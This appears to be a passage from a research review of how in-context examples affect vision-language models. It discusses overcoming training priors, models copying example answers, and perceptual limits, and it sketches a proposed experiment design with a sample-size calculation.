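LLaVA-NeXT 7B is the same model as the Vicuna 7B version of LLaVA 1.6 in the home study. It scored 25% on the red-rectangle task without examples and never scored higher with them. Its developers trained it on one picture at a time. Each picture also takes up hundreds of tokens, so eight examples exceed its limit of roughly 4,000. Extending this limit to 16,000 raised its best score by only about one point, and examples still brought no gain. Adding examples to Abbo and Belpaeme's prompt might therefore have made this model perform worse.

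*In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that examples can change what a model takes from a picture. The researchers edited pictures so that the right answer conflicts with the answer a model's training favours. For instance, models often answer "two" when asked how many legs a three-legged peacock has. The examples in the prompt were balanced across the possible answers, so a model couldn't score higher by favouring the most common one.

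With 16 examples, Qwen3-VL 235B gained 27 points on the edited pictures and 3 on ordinary ones. The 32-billion-parameter version gained 15 points on edited pictures and lost 2 on ordinary ones. Learning the answer format can't explain the gains on edited pictures. Both kinds of picture used the same questions and format, and the models evidently knew the format already, since they did well on ordinary pictures without examples. Smaller versions gained less, and their gains were less specific to the edited pictures.

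The models also attended less to image tokens that represented the expected answer, such as "peacock", and more to those that represented the legs. When the researchers blocked the expected-answer tokens in prompts without examples, Gemma 4 31B's accuracy at counting legs rose from 41% to 59%. Blocking the same number of random tokens helped less. The expected answer had evidently made the model rely less on what the image showed.

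Examples might also help models judge relevance. Wen and colleagues found that models depend more than people do on an object's size, so examples in which a small object matters might weaken that tendency. But Wang and colleagues tested only questions with a right answer, and their examples didn't always help. On leg counting, the 32-billion-parameter model gained 33 points on edited animals but lost 7 on normal ones. Similarly, a model that has just seen several examples of small hazards might overlook a large one.

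### Examples that invite copying

In *What Makes Multimodal In-Context Learning Work?*, Bertini Baldassini, Shukor and colleagues (2024) removed or replaced parts of the examples in prompts to find out what models take from them. They mainly used IDEFICS 9B, an open model that is now old, and gave it no instruction apart from the examples. The average changes below are for questions about pictures, with 16 examples in the prompt.

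| Change to the examples | Change in score |
|---|---|
| Images removed or replaced with random ones | −1.2 to −1.5 points |
| Questions removed | −3.5 points |
| Questions replaced with random ones | −9.5 points |

The model relied much more on the text than on the images. An earlier paper, *Can Multimodal Large Language Models Truly Perform Multimodal In-Context Learning?* (2023), reached the same conclusion. In captioning, by contrast, example captions without their images raised the score by 31 points, apparently because the model picked up their style and vocabulary, and the images added another 20. When random images accompanied the captions, the model defaulted to the most common phrases in the caption collection. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *From Introspection to Best Practices*, also found that how much images and text matter varies by task, and that models may follow a pattern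 in the examples even when it contradicts their training.

The model copied more often when Bertini Baldassini and colleagues chose examples that resembled the test picture. For questions, it gave the same answer as the last example in 12% of cases, not counting "yes" and "no". For captions, it repeated the last example's caption in 24% of cases with four examples and 4% with 32. Exact copies were extremely rare with random examples. Some of the matches may have been correct, since similar pictures often have similar answers and the most similar example came last. But when the researchers reversed the order, the model still tended to repeat recent answers, though less often.

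SalBench, the odd-object test by Dahou and colleagues, may contain a more extreme case. These are average F1 scores for naming the feature that makes an object odd, given zero, three and five examples.

| Model | Photographs: 0, 3, 5 examples | Grids: 0, 3, 5 examples |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 48%, 39%, 42% | 89%, 88%, 86% |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 42%, 44%, 44% | 89%, 89%, 90% |
| Idefics2-8B | 20%, 21%, 35% | 64%, 66%, 67% |
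| InternVL-4B | 27%, 28%, 33% | 42%, 17%, 17% |
| VILA-1.5-8B | 24%, 25%, 23% | 40%, 17%, 17% |
| LLaVA 1.6 7B | 25%, 7%, 11% | 16%, 16%, 16% |

Of the 12 models that received examples, seven did better on the photographs with five examples than with none, but only three did better on the grids. InternVL-4B, VILA and Phi-3 all ended at 17.0% on the grids, close to the 17.05% a model would score by answering "orientation" every time. The examples seem to have led all three to give a single answer, perhaps one that appeared in them.

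Examples helped the two strongest models when a red box marked the odd shape in a grid. GPT-4o's score rose from 74% to 87%, and Qwen2-VL-72B's from 75% to 88%. Without examples, the box had lowered both models' scores, possibly because it is a conspicuous coloured shape too. The examples may have taught the models to ignore it.

### Details that examples can't supply

Examples can't make up for information the model doesn't get from the picture. Gao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, tested this with the Turing Eye Test, 490 images that contain hidden text, distorted characters, colour-blindness patterns or fused Chinese characters. Fifteen models, most of them from 2024 and 2025, scored close to zero. Three examples hardly helped the three models that received them. The main exception was Gemini 2.5 Pro on the fused characters. Its first answer was right for three of 40 images,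 compared with one without examples, and with 32 attempts at each image it solved eight, compared with two.

Further training of Qwen2.5-VL 7B showed that the problem lay in its image encoder. Training only the encoder raised first-attempt scores on three of the tasks from zero to between 87% and 94%, while training only the language model left them below 1%. The test measures perception rather than relevance, since the model doesn't have to choose what to look for. Wang and colleagues found a milder version of this limit when models had to count between 8 and 16 simple shapes. Examples raised accuracy for some numbers and lowered it for others.

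Examples of small hazards in home scenes would have the same limit, and might lead a model to describe a hazard that isn't there.

### A test on home scenes

An experiment on relevance would need many more than the 12 scenes in the home study. Suppose a researcher compares two prompts on the same scenes. Let $D$ be the share of scenes on which only one of the prompts produces the consensus answer, and $d$ the difference between the two scores. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% limit, the researcher needs about

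$$n \approx \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{D}+0.84\sqrt{D-d^2}\right)^2}{d^2}$$

scenes. If the prompts differ on 30% of scenes and one scores 10 points higher, $n$ is about 233.

At least 30 people would say what matters most in each photograph. Half the photographs should contain a large, central object that few people choose, so that a model can't succeed by naming the biggest object.

A test of prompt format would use four prompts that ask the same question. Two would put the question between dialogue markers, and two would give it as plain text. One prompt in each pair would also end with "The most important thing in this picture is", which in the dialogue version would begin the assistant's turn. This separates the effect of the markers from the effect of the opening words. Running all four prompts on the base and instruction-tuned versions of one model would show whether the markers matter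 only after instruction tuning. A "none" option would clash with the opening words, so it belongs in a separate run.

To test examples, the researcher would keep one of these formats and compare four sets of examples with a prompt that has none.

| Examples in the prompt | Result to look for | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs with the answers most people gave | More matches with people | Any of the three effects |
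| The same answers beside the wrong photographs | Just as many matches | The model learned mainly format and wording |
| Photographs with their largest object as the answer | More answers that name the largest object | The model learned which kind of element counts |
| Photographs in which the answer is always "the dog" | More dogs that people passed over, or that aren't there | Copying |

Each set needs several versions with different photographs and orders, or the result may depend on which example comes last. Wang and colleagues used ten versions for each task. Raters who don't know which prompt produced an answer would read all of it, not only the first sentence, and record separately whether it names an element ($q$ in the earlier calculation) and which one ($r$).

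If models are shown correct examples, a second group of people should also see them before answering. In the study by Wen and colleagues, only the participants saw samples, so people and models were not treated the same way. If the examples change what people choose, the models that saw them should be compared with this second group.
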